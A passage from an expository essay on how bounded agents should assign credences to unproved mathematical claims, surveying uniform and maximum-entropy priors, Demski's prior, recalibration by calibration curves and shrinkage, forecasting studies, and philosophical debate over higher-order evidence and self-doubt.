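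Pettigrew gives the example of an urn that holds four balls, either one or three of them green. You draw a ball, put it back and draw again. There are eight combinations of urn and draws, and if you give each a credence of 1/8, seeing a green ball first leaves your credence in a second green ball at 1/2. If you instead start with equal credence in the two possible urns and let their contents fix the chances of each draw, your credence in a second green ball rises to 5/8. Under Pettigrew's general rule, an agent can choose these better credences only if it puts at least 9/16 of its weight on the best two of the eight outcomes. He allows both sets of credences, and admits that this makes refusing to learn rationally permissible. That may be tolerable in a theory of what rationality permits, but it's poor advice for an agent that wants to be accurate.

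Laplace's rule has its own problem in mathematics, where a run of successes need not resemble draws from an urn. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. After those forty successes, the rule gives a credence of 41/42 that the next value is prime, but that value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Carnap later added a parameter, λ, that controls how slowly an agent learns. The credence in the tenth of the ten claims after nine successes then becomes (9 + λ/2)/(9 + λ). This is 10/11 when λ is 2 and about 0.66 when λ is 20, and it falls towards 1/2 as λ grows. There is no agreed value for λ, and the right one presumably differs between the digits of pi and the cases of a promising conjecture.

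### Spreading probability over what is not yet refuted

A more careful version of the fallback lets the agent use what it has proved. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces it with a robot that wins a cookie if it names the last digit of the trillionth prime within ten seconds. The robot proves what it can in that time, then gives everything else the maximum-entropy probabilities, which are as spread out as the proved facts allow.

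The entropy of a list of probabilities is −Σ p log p. Before the robot has proved anything, entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. When the robot proves that some combinations of true and false are impossible, it deletes them and shares the probability equally among the rest.

The robot starts with ten claims, one for each digit, such as "the last digit is 3". It doesn't yet know that they exclude each other, so it gives each of the 1,024 combinations a probability of 1/1024, and each digit has a credence of 1/2. It then proves that at least one claim is true, which leaves 1,023 combinations and raises the credence in each digit slightly, to 512/1023. Proving that no two claims are true together leaves ten combinations and a credence of 1/10 for each digit. Ruling out the even digits and 5 leaves four combinations and a credence of 1/4 for each remaining digit. The same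 calculation therefore gives 1/2, 1/10 or 1/4, which seemed to be competing answers, depending on what the robot has proved.

The post gives a smaller example with three claims, A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. The last column below adds the total Brier score for the three credences if A is true.

| Proved so far | Combinations left | Credence in A | Total Brier score if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
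| Nothing | 8 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| At least one is true | 7 | 4/7 | 0.84 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 | 0.88 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 | 1.06 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

The last proof does not mention A, but it still changes the credence in A, so the robot has to keep track of everything connected with the claim it cares about. More worryingly, the first proof makes the credences less accurate whichever of the three claims is true. If A is the true one, the next two proofs make them less accurate still, so a robot that runs out of time after these three correct proofs would have had more accurate credences if it had proved nothing.

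This version handles known connections well, because the robot assigns a credence of 1/4 to the conjunction of two claims it has not linked. The robot can also use a base rate if it has proved one. If it knows that exactly 78,498 of the numbers below one million are prime, it spreads its probability evenly over all the ways of choosing that many numbers, so each number has a probability of about 0.08 of being prime.

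A robot that falls back on uniform probabilities does not learn from examples, though. After confirming nine of ten claims, it still gives the tenth a probability of 1/2, because the two remaining combinations of truth values are equally probable. If it tested a thousand numbers near 10^100 and found four or five primes, it would still give the next number a 1/2 probability of being prime.

The robot's credences also still depend on which claims it considers. Suppose it gives a credence of 1/2 to A, "the last digit is 7". It then thinks of another claim, "the last two digits are 77", and sees that this entails A. This rules out one of the four combinations of truth values, the one in which the new claim is true and A is false. A is true in two of the remaining three, so its credence rises to 2/3. Adding "the last three digits are 777" raises it to 3/4, even though the robot has only thought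 of more special cases and has learned nothing about the prime.

Listing all the combinations is practical only for small sets of claims, and the problem is worse in languages with "every" and "some". *On Learning to Prove* (2019) assigns probabilities to a complete list of the possibilities such a language can describe, and the space this takes grows faster than exponentially as statements nest these words more deeply.

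### Priors over whole theories

The even spread fails to learn because it treats a world where a pattern holds as just one more combination. A different approach gives extra weight to simple general claims. In 2012, Abram Demski, later a co-author of the survey of embedded agents, proposed a prior (a set of starting credences) that does this by building theories at random. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note on work by Paul Christiano and others at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the procedure:

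1. Draw a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−length), so that each extra symbol halves its chance.
2. Keep drawing, skipping any sentence that contradicts the ones already accepted or follows from them.
3. Take the credence in a claim to be the probability that this process makes it true.

The accepted sentences never conflict, so the resulting credences are coherent. The prior also allows learning from evidence. Suppose that in 1 run out of 100 the process accepts the general claim "all ten are true" early on, and that otherwise it settles the ten claims by tossing fair coins. Coin tossing gives nine heads in a row once in 512 runs. After nine confirmations, the probability of the general claim therefore rises from 1 per cent to about 84 per cent, and the credence in the tenth claim is about 0.92. That is close to Laplace's 10/11, but it comes from giving the general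 claim some probability at the start.

Demski's prior handles base rates badly. Hahn considers an agent that knows only that exactly 90 per cent of 10^100 unrelated claims are true, so its credence in each should be about 0.9. Demski's process tosses a fair coin for each claim it reaches until 10 per cent of all the claims have come up false. This takes about a fifth of the claims, and the rest must then be true. If the process reached the claims in random order, each would have a 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9 chance of being true. But it reaches short sentences first, so claim number 0 stays at about 0.5, as does any claim whose number has a short formula. The even spread over unrefuted combinations gets this case right because it treats all the claims alike.

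The list problem also returns in another form because the weights depend on length. An agent that invents a short word for a long idea makes claims about that idea more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection to Carnap from Imre Lakatos, who pointed out that scientific progress often changes the language of science.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues start from conditions that a good prior should meet. One, named after Haim Gaifman, requires the credence in "every case holds" to be the limit of the credences in "the first n cases hold" as n grows. Another, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, roughly requires a positive credence in every sentence that could be true. The paper proves that priors meeting both conditions exist.

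Together, these two conditions let an agent confirm a general law. After the agent has verified the first n cases, its credence in the law is its original credence in the law divided by its original credence that those n cases all hold. Gaifman's condition makes the divisor fall towards the original credence in the law as n grows. Since that credence is positive, the ratio rises towards 1. An agent using Carnap's rule can't confirm a law with infinitely many cases, because for any λ the rule gives the law a credence of 0, however many cases the agent has checked.

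In arithmetic, credences that accept the basic axioms and satisfy Gaifman's condition have to match truth in the ordinary whole numbers, and no formula of arithmetic can define such credences. The conditions also leave a choice to make, because, as Hutter and colleagues note, an agent's knowledge seldom fixes a single probability for every sentence. They suggest choosing a starting distribution and changing it as little as possible to fit the known probabilities, which can include a base rate. If the starting distribution is uniform over a finite list, this is again the maximum entropy method.

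*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified version of Demski's prior that draws random computer programs, each of which prints a list of sentences. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that this gives a positive probability to theories with infinitely many axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, because one short program can print all the axioms. But *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues, in a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap, that the modified version still learns less well from observations than Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that favours short programs.

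*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* applies the worst-case argument to whole theories instead. The agent picks the credences that score best when an adversary answers the open questions in the way that hurts the agent's score most. The paper rates the result below both versions of Demski's prior.

None of this is much use to a robot with ten seconds to answer. Hahn thinks an agent with a finite set of sentences could compute Demski's prior, but probably not quickly. He also sees no clear way to update the prior quickly when the agent proves something new.

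## Correcting credences from a record of past errors

Recalibration corrects an agent's judgement using a record of how that judgement has performed. An agent that falls back on uniform probabilities discards its judgement, even if it has such a record.

Such a record is often easier to build for logical claims than for forecasts, because the agent doesn't have to wait for events. It can judge a batch of numbers at a glance and test them for factors later, when it has computing time to spare. The procedure has four steps:

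1. Choose a class of claims and state a credence in each before working out the answer.
2. Work out which of the claims are true.
3. Group the claims by stated credence and find the share of true claims in each group. These shares make up the calibration curve.
4. Look up the raw credence in a new claim of the same kind on the curve, and adopt the share found there.

The overconfident judge of primes, whose curve corrects 0.6 to 0.3, should not apply the curve again to 0.3. That point on the curve describes numbers the judge initially gave only a 0.3 probability of being prime.

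Each group needs a fair number of cases, so forecasters with short records usually fit a smooth curve instead. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* gives a common formula, in which x is the stated credence and c the corrected one:

log(c/(1 − c)) = γ log(x/(1 − x)) + τ

The formula raises the stated odds to the power γ and then multiplies them by a constant, e^τ. With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0, a credence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), which suits an overconfident agent. With γ = 2, a credence of 0.6 becomes 0.69, which suits an underconfident one. The constant corrects credences that are consistently too high or too low. If it halves all odds, 0.5 becomes 1/3. If an agent with a credence of 0.5 in both a claim and its negation halved the odds of each, the results would sum to 2/3, so it should correct one and give the other the remainder. Machine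 learning researchers call fitting this curve Platt scaling.

### Roush's rule

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argues that rationality requires this kind of correction. In *Second Guessing* (2009), she imagines a witness who is 95 per cent confident that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. The witness has learned nothing new about John, but it seems wrong for her to remain 95 per cent confident.

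Write P for the agent's credences and PR for objective probabilities. The agent's calibration curve for a claim q is then:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

In words, the objective probability of q is y when the agent believes q to degree x. Under Roush's rule, Re-Cal, an agent that learns its credence x and the matching value y should move its credence in q to y. If claims that the witness believes to degree 0.95 have a probability of 0.7, she should lower her credence in them to 0.7. The rule can also raise a credence if the agent learns it has been underconfident.

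Roush defends the rule by arguing that the witness cannot satisfy two principles at once. The first requires a credence of x in q to stay at x whatever you believe about your own reliability. The second, the Principal Principle, requires your credence to match what you take the objective probability to be. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.7 in heads. Roush keeps the Principal Principle because it is more plausible and explains why the witness should back down.

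This argument has a small gap. "My credence is x" and "the probability of q when my credence is x is y" do not by themselves entail that the probability of q is y. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) closes the gap with Peter Vranas's variant of the Principal Principle. Under this variant, if B is true and the objective probability of q given B is y, your credence in q should be y. Here B is the fact that your credence is x.

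This defence is harder to apply to logical claims. The objective probability that 221 is prime is 0, because 221 is 13 × 17, so the Principal Principle again seems to require the agent to be certain that 221 is not prime. To avoid this, the agent has to interpret y as a frequency, the share of true claims in a class whose members it cannot yet tell apart. That interpretation fits Roush's examples of track records, but the rule then has to include a choice of class. Her argument also assumes that the agent's credences are coherent, which a bounded agent cannot guarantee.

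A rival to Roush's rule is harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a proposal by Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz (2015) for two people, Anton and Ana, who reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. Under the proposal, both should have a credence of 0.6 in the conclusion that the evidence supports, which is Anton's. Ana cannot follow this advice because she has misread the evidence and doesn't know it. In mathematics, the axioms support the right answer, so the advice would be to give 0.6 to whichever answer is right. Roush's rule instead starts from the agent's own credence, which the agent can look up.

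An agent is rarely sure of its own calibration curve. For this case, Roush takes a weighted average:

new credence = s·x + (1 − s)·u

Here s is the agent's credence that x needs no correction, and u is the credence it should have if x does need correction. Suppose the agent is 50 per cent sure that it judged reliably and has no idea which way it would have erred, so u is 0.5. A credence of 0.99 then falls to 0.745, and 0.7 falls to 0.6, while 0.5 is unchanged. If s drops to 0.3, the 0.99 falls to about 0.65. If s is 0, every credence becomes 0.5.

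The value of 1/2 for u comes from treating every objective probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which again applies the Principle of Indifference. An agent that knows a base rate can choose a better value. For "this number below one million is prime", u should be about 0.08, so a half-trusted judgement of 0.6 becomes 0.34 instead of the 0.55 that u = 1/2 would give.

### When a biased judgement still beats 1/2

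Average scores supply a simpler argument for correction, which needs neither coherence nor the Principal Principle. Suppose an agent gives a credence of x to each claim in a class, and a share r of the claims are true. A true claim costs it (1 − x)² and a false one x², so its average Brier score is:

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = r(1 − r) + (x − r)²

The term r(1 − r) is the loss from being unable to tell the true claims in the class from the false ones. The term (x − r)² is the loss from stating a credence x that differs from r, and recalibration removes it by setting x equal to r. With a uniform credence of 1/2, the second term is (1/2 − r)², and the total loss is 0.25 for every value of r.

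Raw judgement therefore scores better than 1/2 only if x is nearer to r than 1/2 is. For a credence above 1/2, r must lie above the midpoint between x and 1/2. Suppose an agent says 0.9 and is right 70 per cent of the time. The unavoidable term is 0.21. Keeping 0.9 adds 0.04, and so does switching to 1/2, so both policies score 0.25. The corrected credence of 0.7 scores 0.21.

An agent that assigns 0.9 to claims that are true only 65 per cent of the time would do better to assign 1/2 to all of them. The more confident a credence is, the more accurate the agent has to be for it to be worth keeping. The agent should replace a credence of 0.99 with 1/2 if such claims are true less than 74.5 per cent of the time, but a credence of 0.6 only if they are true less than 55 per cent of the time. The same agent may therefore do well to replace only its strong credences.

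If the agent knows r, correction never scores worse than either alternative. It ties with the uniform credence only when r is exactly 1/2, and with raw judgement only when the agent has no error to correct.

### The cost of a short record

In practice the agent has to estimate r from past cases. If k of n similar claims were true, the obvious estimate is k/n. This is right on average but varies by luck, and its average squared error is r(1 − r)/n. (That assumes the cases are independent and that the new claim comes from the same class.) The average score of the corrected credence is therefore:

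r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)/n

Correction beats 1/2 once the error of the estimate is smaller than (r − 1/2)², the error of the uniform credence.

| Share of claims that are true (r) | Most that correction can gain over 1/2 | Past cases needed to beat 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 0.51 | 0.0001 | 2,500 |

So an agent needs a long record only when using one would improve its score very little. But it doesn't know r in advance, and relying on a very short record can make its score much worse. After a single past case, the estimate is either 0 or 1. If r is 0.55, the average score is 0.495, about twice as bad as saying 1/2.

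Small biases also take many cases to correct. If the agent says 0.75 and r is 0.7, keeping the raw credence adds only 0.0025 to the expected squared error. The estimate from the record does better only once the agent has 85 cases, compared with six for the agent that says 0.9.

### Shrinking the estimate towards 1/2

The remedy for a short record is shrinkage, which means pulling the estimate towards a safe value and relaxing the pull as cases accumulate. The agent can do this by adding m imaginary cases to the record, half of them true:

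corrected credence = (k + m/2)/(n + m)

This gives exactly 1/2 when there is no record and approaches k/n as the record grows. Recalibration therefore starts from the uniform credence and moves away from it at a speed that depends on m. Two imaginary cases give Laplace's rule of succession, and m has the same role as Carnap's λ, except that the agent is learning about its own judgement.

Shrinkage makes the estimate wrong on average but much less variable. The corrected credence now scores:

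r(1 − r) + [n·r(1 − r) + m²(r − 1/2)²]/(n + m)²

Comparing this with 0.25 shows that each imaginary case reduces by two the number of real cases needed to beat 1/2. At r = 0.7, the threshold was 5.25 real cases. With m = 2 it drops to 1.25, so the agent gains from the second case on, and with m = 10 it gains from the first. At r = 0.55, ten imaginary cases lower the threshold from 100 real cases to 80.

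The agent now risks very little before it reaches the threshold. With m = 10, its average score is never more than 0.00625 worse than that of the uniform credence, whatever r is and however short the record. The largest loss occurs at r = 1/2 after ten cases. If the agent has any prospect of collecting a record, the chance to gain 0.04 or more is worth that risk. Heavier shrinkage reduces the risk further but makes worse use of long records. At r = 0.7 with 100 real cases, ten imaginary cases leave an excess error of about 0.002, and fifty leave 0.005.

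The result depends on what the agent shrinks towards. If it shrinks towards its stated credence, an agent with no record keeps that credence. If it knows a base rate, it should shrink towards that. Uniform credence is the right limit for an agent with no record, no base rate and no reason to think its judgement is better than chance.

### Evidence from forecasters

Researchers have mostly tested recalibration on forecasts of events. The scoring arithmetic is the same for mathematical claims, though the typical errors may differ.

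One test used forecasts from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a project that asked online volunteers for the probabilities of events such as a downgrade of Greek government debt. The researchers took 176 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, on which 1,401 people had made forecasts. They fitted the log-odds curve to 90 per cent of the questions, used it to correct forecasts on the other 10 per cent, and repeated this with a different 10 per cent each time until they had covered every question.

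The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.153, well below 0.25. Correcting that average lowered the score to 0.120, a 22 per cent improvement (95 per cent interval 9 to 35). Correcting each person's forecasts and then averaging the log odds gave a score of 0.112.

In this last version, the fitted curve turned a stated 0.5 into 0.33 and a stated 0.2 into 0.09. The researchers attribute much of this downward shift to most of the events not happening. The correction therefore largely adjusted for a base rate that the volunteers had neglected, and the same curve would make estimates worse on questions where most answers are yes.

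In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) asked where improvements in forecasting come from. They used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organizers trained some forecasters in probability, put some into teams, and each year picked out the top 2 per cent as "superforecasters". Their model represents a forecaster's view of an event as a single number on a scale of evidence. Bias shifts the number up or down. Information is the part of its variation that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the rest. Because their effects interact, the researchers changed the three in every possible order and averaged the results.

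| Comparison, 30 days before the outcome | Brier score | Cut due to less bias | Cut due to more information | Cut due to less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction made the largest contribution each time, even for the training, which the organizers had designed to reduce bias. By the model's estimate, removing all noise would cut a typical group's score by about half, and removing all bias by about a quarter. The superforecasters were a selected group, so their row compares good forecasters with ordinary ones and doesn't estimate the effect of an intervention on a random person.

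Events in the last comparison happened about 20 per cent of the time, so always forecasting this base rate of 0.2 would have scored 0.16. The untrained individuals scored 0.19, which was better than the uniform credence but worse than the constant forecast.

Noise makes forecasts too extreme by pushing some of them towards 0 and 1. A calibration curve can pull these back, but it cannot recover the information lost to the noise. In the model, forecasters with information I and noise N who know their own errors and allow for them perfectly do as well as noise-free forecasters with information I²/(I + N). For the untrained individuals, I was 0.32 and N was 1.02, on a scale where information of 1 is omniscience. Perfect correction would leave them with the equivalent of noise-free information of 0.08.

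Averaging several judgements helps more. If the same forecaster could make ten judgements with independent noise and average them on the model's scale, N would fall to about 0.10 and the equivalent information would rise to 0.24. A bounded agent whose judgements vary at random should therefore make several, average them, and correct the average.

Correction alone can greatly improve language models' judgements when the raw judgements are bad. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests seven models, fitting each correction curve on half of the cases in a field and scoring it on the other half. Correction lowered the Brier scores of the four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of the three trained models by at most 0.007. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 0.200 after correction, clearly better than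 the 0.25 it would get by saying 1/2 every time. If its gain was in the range for models without special training, its raw score was at least 0.277, which is worse than saying 1/2 every time.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that, on nine datasets, correction barely changed how well language models ranked likely claims above unlikely ones. Correction often cut calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but the Brier scores stayed high. A rising calibration curve changes an agent's credences but keeps their order, so an agent that cannot tell true claims from false ones gains only calibration. When the raw judgement carries no information, the curve is flat and every claim gets the base rate.

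An agent needs new information to do better than this. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a correction method that also learns from human forecasts improved the score of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, from 0.146 to 0.125, and slightly improved its ranking of the questions. The human forecasts scored 0.061.

### Which past cases count

All of these results depend on a record of the right kind of case. Even the direction of the error varies. Eyewitnesses are overconfident, and so were the language models that used human forecasts. But according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people who forecast events tend to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, and averages of their forecasts can also be too far from 0 and 1.

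*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages several forecasts from a language model and then pushes the average away from 1/2. With a curve fitted to similar questions, it scored 0.1071. With a curve fitted to a different kind of question, it scored 0.1104, slightly worse than the 0.1076 it got from a fixed formula with no fitting. A fixed formula can also make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests one from earlier work that multiplies the log odds by √3, which turns 0.6 into 0.67. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

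Roush advises the agent to use the most specific class that it has reason to think relevant and for which it has data, but specific classes have short records. Suppose an agent has given thousands of numbers a 0.6 probability of being prime, and 30 per cent of them are prime. Among those it looked at for a full second, the long-run share is 40 per cent. For one of these numbers, an estimate from the broad class has a squared error of (0.4 − 0.3)², or 0.01. An estimate from n cases in the narrow class has an expected squared error of 0.24/n, so the narrow class is better only when it has at least 25 cases.

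The agent can use both estimates by shrinking the narrow one towards the broad one. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this by averaging the curve for each type of question with the overall curve. The curve for a type with n past cases gets a weight of n/(n + 50), and the overall curve gets the rest, so the type's curve has a weight of one sixth after ten cases and a half after fifty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a single curve for nine sources of questions and shifts it up or down for each source, with a penalty on large shifts. For language models that revise computer code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes separate curves for clusters of similar cases. A case that fits no cluster is either corrected with the overall curve or left at its raw confidence.

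Finer classes are not always worthwhile. In the test with internet volunteers, a separate curve for each person improved the average score only from 0.112 to 0.110 and made the forecast worse on 131 of the 176 questions. A claim can also belong to several classes, none of which contains another, and simple shrinkage does not cover that case.

A long record can also mislead, because its cases may not be independent. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its results on past data may be optimistic, because forecasts about the same question on other dates could remain in the data used to fit the curve. In mathematics, a hundred instances of one conjecture may be all true or all false, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single instance.

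An agent can only record its errors on logical claims that it has managed to settle, and these are the easier ones. An agent that learned its curve on numbers below one million has no direct record for numbers near 10^100. If it corrects 0.6 to 0.3 there, the result will be far too high, because primes are much rarer. It can do better by applying the same change in odds that it learned on the smaller numbers. Below one million, a rating of 0.6 raised the probability of being prime from the base rate of 0.08 to 0.3, which multiplies the odds by about five. Near 10^100, where 1 number in 230 is prime, the same factor gives a credence of about 0.02. This assumes that the agent's glance is as informative about hundred-digit numbers as about short ones, so it is worth spending some computation to test at least a few of the long numbers.

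## Doubting one's own reasoning

A calibration curve describes how an agent reasons under the conditions in which it built its record. Sometimes the agent works out an answer and then learns that conditions were not normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example. Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps strongly support one answer or the other, and she correctly calculates that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

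The news about her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. It doesn't change the amount of fuel in the tank, and someone on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to doubt her calculation. If the readings entail that she has enough fuel, they still entail it after she has looked at the altimeter. But she would be reckless to head out over the Pacific without allowing for the chance that the altitude may have impaired her reasoning.

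### Treating oneself as a thermometer

You can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works, as long as you know how accurate it tends to be. In 2009 the philosopher Roger White discussed, but did not defend, a rule that treats your own reasoning the same way. Under this rule, your credence in a conclusion should equal the reliability you would have expected of yourself before you drew it. If you are unsure how reliable you are, you average the possibilities, weighting each by how likely you think it is. Aisha's credence that she has enough fuel should therefore be 0.5 under the rule. If she thought it equally likely that pilots in her state are right 50 or 90 per cent of the time, it should be 0.7.

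The word "beforehand" is essential. Without it, Aisha could argue that she concluded she has enough fuel, that she does have enough, and that the thin air has therefore not affected her. Defenders of such rules say she must set aside the reasoning in question when she estimates how far to trust it.

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object that White's rule ignores whether the agent reasoned well. Suppose some evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, but someone with no reason to doubt herself misreads it and ends up with a credence of 0.8 in the opposite claim. She expected to be 80 per cent reliable, so she has followed White's rule. Their own rule, Evidential Calibration, also uses the agent's expected reliability, but as the credence in whichever answer the evidence actually favours. This is the rule that Ana could not follow because she had misread her evidence. It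 works better as a standard for judging reasoners than as a method for them to use.

In the full version of their example, Anton is an anaesthesiologist choosing between two doses, A and B. He correctly works out that B is right, and then hears that he has eaten mushrooms that leave doctors only 60 per cent reliable at this task. Under Evidential Calibration, his credence in B should be 0.6, whether his medical evidence supported B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Ignoring the strength of the evidence seems odd. Sliwa and Horowitz reply that if stronger evidence reduced the effect of self-doubt, the effect would be smaller in mathematics, where a valid proof gives its conclusion the strongest possible support. But doubts about one's reasoning undermine a long calculation as easily as anything else. This is a good reply, because an agent that can't tell whether its proof is valid can't rely on the support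 a valid proof provides.

The rule has another odd result. Anton thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his evidence favours B, in which case his credence in B should be 0.6, and a 0.4 chance that it favours A, in which case his credence in B should be 0.4. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.52, so by his own reckoning his credence of 0.6 may be too high and is definitely not too low. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this result. An agent that wants accurate credences should accept it too, because doctors in Anton's position choose the right dose 60 per cent of the time, not 52.

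### The case for keeping the conclusion

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that self-doubt should not lower Aisha's credence at all. Suppose her readings entail that she has enough fuel. Rationality requires her to believe what her evidence entails, and she still has the readings after learning about her altitude. If rationality also required her to suspend judgement because of the news about her altitude, she could not meet both requirements.

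Lasonen-Aarnio considers several solutions and finds a problem with each. The requirement could have an exception for cases of self-doubt, but an agent can also come to doubt its use of a rule with exceptions. Ranking the rules only moves the problem to the highest-ranked rule. A single rule that gave the right response to every possible situation would be too complex for anyone to grasp. And if that rule were immune to doubt, it would be unclear why Aisha's original rule shouldn't be immune too. On this view, Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this.

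Michael Titelbaum (2015) rejects that combination because he thinks it is irrational to hold a belief while judging the belief irrational. He argues that it is irrational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. If Aisha were fully rational, she therefore could not be wrong about what her situation requires, though she might be unsure which situation she is in. The related "steadfast" view is that she should dismiss the warning and keep both her conclusion and her trust in it.

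Sliwa and Horowitz reply to the first of these views by repeating Anton's case. Suppose he correctly calculates doses for twenty patients and is highly confident of each, while believing that he is only 60 per cent reliable. He can now count twenty correct answers out of twenty, which would have a chance of about 1 in 27,000 at that reliability. He therefore concludes that the mushrooms haven't affected him, without having checked any of the doses. On the steadfast view, he could reach the same conclusion after one patient.

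Miriam Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make, which explains much of the disagreement. If you always run late, "leave at 10:30" may be the best plan to follow while "leave at 10" is the best plan to make. Similarly, "believe what the readings entail" would give Aisha a Brier score near 0 if she followed it perfectly. But pilots who try to follow it at her altitude put 0.99 on conclusions that are wrong half the time, for an average score of 0.49, while those who move to 0.5 score 0.25.

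The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Horowitz (2019). If good consequences justify a plan, "eat a sandwich before reasoning" might count as a rule of rationality, and the best plan may differ from person to person. These are problems for a general theory of rationality, but a bounded agent wants a plan that suits its own limits, and that plan may well include eating before reasoning. By 2020 Lasonen-Aarnio herself accepted that we can criticize Aisha for a disposition to ignore such warnings, even if Aisha responds correctly to her evidence this time.

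### Self-doubt and coherence

This kind of correction conflicts with the probability axioms when the conclusion is a matter of logic. A coherent agent is certain of every logical truth, and Bayesian updating cannot lower that certainty, because a logical truth holds in every possibility that the evidence leaves open. So a coherent agent that learns it has been drugged remains certain of every theorem.

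Talbott (2016), in *A non-probabilist principle of higher-order reasoning*, concludes that the probability axioms are the wrong standard for people. In one example, Ian knows only that each digit turns up about equally often in the first 1.2 trillion digits of pi, so he gives each candidate for the trillionth digit a credence of 0.1. His friend Dewey is certain, on a hunch, that the digit is 2, which Talbott reports is correct. Dewey's credence is therefore rational according to the axioms, and Ian's is not. Talbott adds that Dewey still ranks above Ian if we measure degrees of incoherence, as Seidenfeld and colleagues propose.

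Talbott's alternative compares a credence with the expected success rate of the process that produced it. Suppose David works out an 18 per cent tip in his head, gets $4.59, and is 99 per cent confident of the result. He then estimates that his calculations of this kind have been right 95 per cent of the time. This estimate is lower than his credence, so he should reduce his credence to 95 per cent. If he also checked the sum on a calculator and expects such results to be right 99 per cent of the time, he can keep his original credence. In general, an estimate for a more specific kind of process overrides one for a broader kind.

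The correction resembles Roush's rule, but Talbott doesn't require the agent's credences to be coherent. He extends the correction to logic itself. Some respected philosophers defend theories of truth that make exceptions to the classical rule that every claim is either true or not true. Talbott argues that someone who hasn't read these philosophers should give their theories some credence, whereas a coherent agent gives them 0 and so has no reason to read them. He accepts that this leaves people certain of nothing, including his own principle. Given the history of mistakes in the subject, he thinks any substantive principle about rational belief almost surely deserves a credence below 0.5.

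David's doubt does expose him to a sure loss. If he has a credence of 0.95 that $4.59 is the right tip, he will sell a ticket for $95 that pays $100 if it is. Since $4.59 is the right tip, he is certain to lose $5. But as with Savage's bettor, the buyer has to do the calculation to know this. A bounded agent should take that risk, since the alternative is to be certain of every sum it does, including the 5 per cent it gets wrong.

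### What to believe if the argument fails

Doubting an argument is different from believing that its conclusion is false. *Suspiciously balanced evidence*, a forum post on why people's probabilities tend to cluster in the middle of the scale, warns against confusing the two and describes a way to keep them apart. It needs three numbers:

- c, the chance that the argument is sound
- q, the credence that the argument supports if it is sound
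- b, the credence the claim should have if the argument fails

The agent's credence in the claim is then:

p = cq + (1 − c)b

This is the same kind of average that Roush uses for an agent unsure of its calibration curve. Suppose an argument has a 0.9 chance of being sound and, if sound, gives a claim a probability of 0.99. If the agent would otherwise give the claim 1/2, p is 0.891 + 0.05, or 0.941. If claims of this kind are true only one time in ten, and the failed argument tells the agent nothing more, b is 0.1 and p is 0.901. The last column below shows the result when the agent treats a failed argument as proof that the claim is false, which is the confusion the post warns about.

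| Chance that the argument is sound (c) | p if b = 0.5 | p if b = 0.1 | p if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 | 0.941 | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.545 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.278 | 0.198 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

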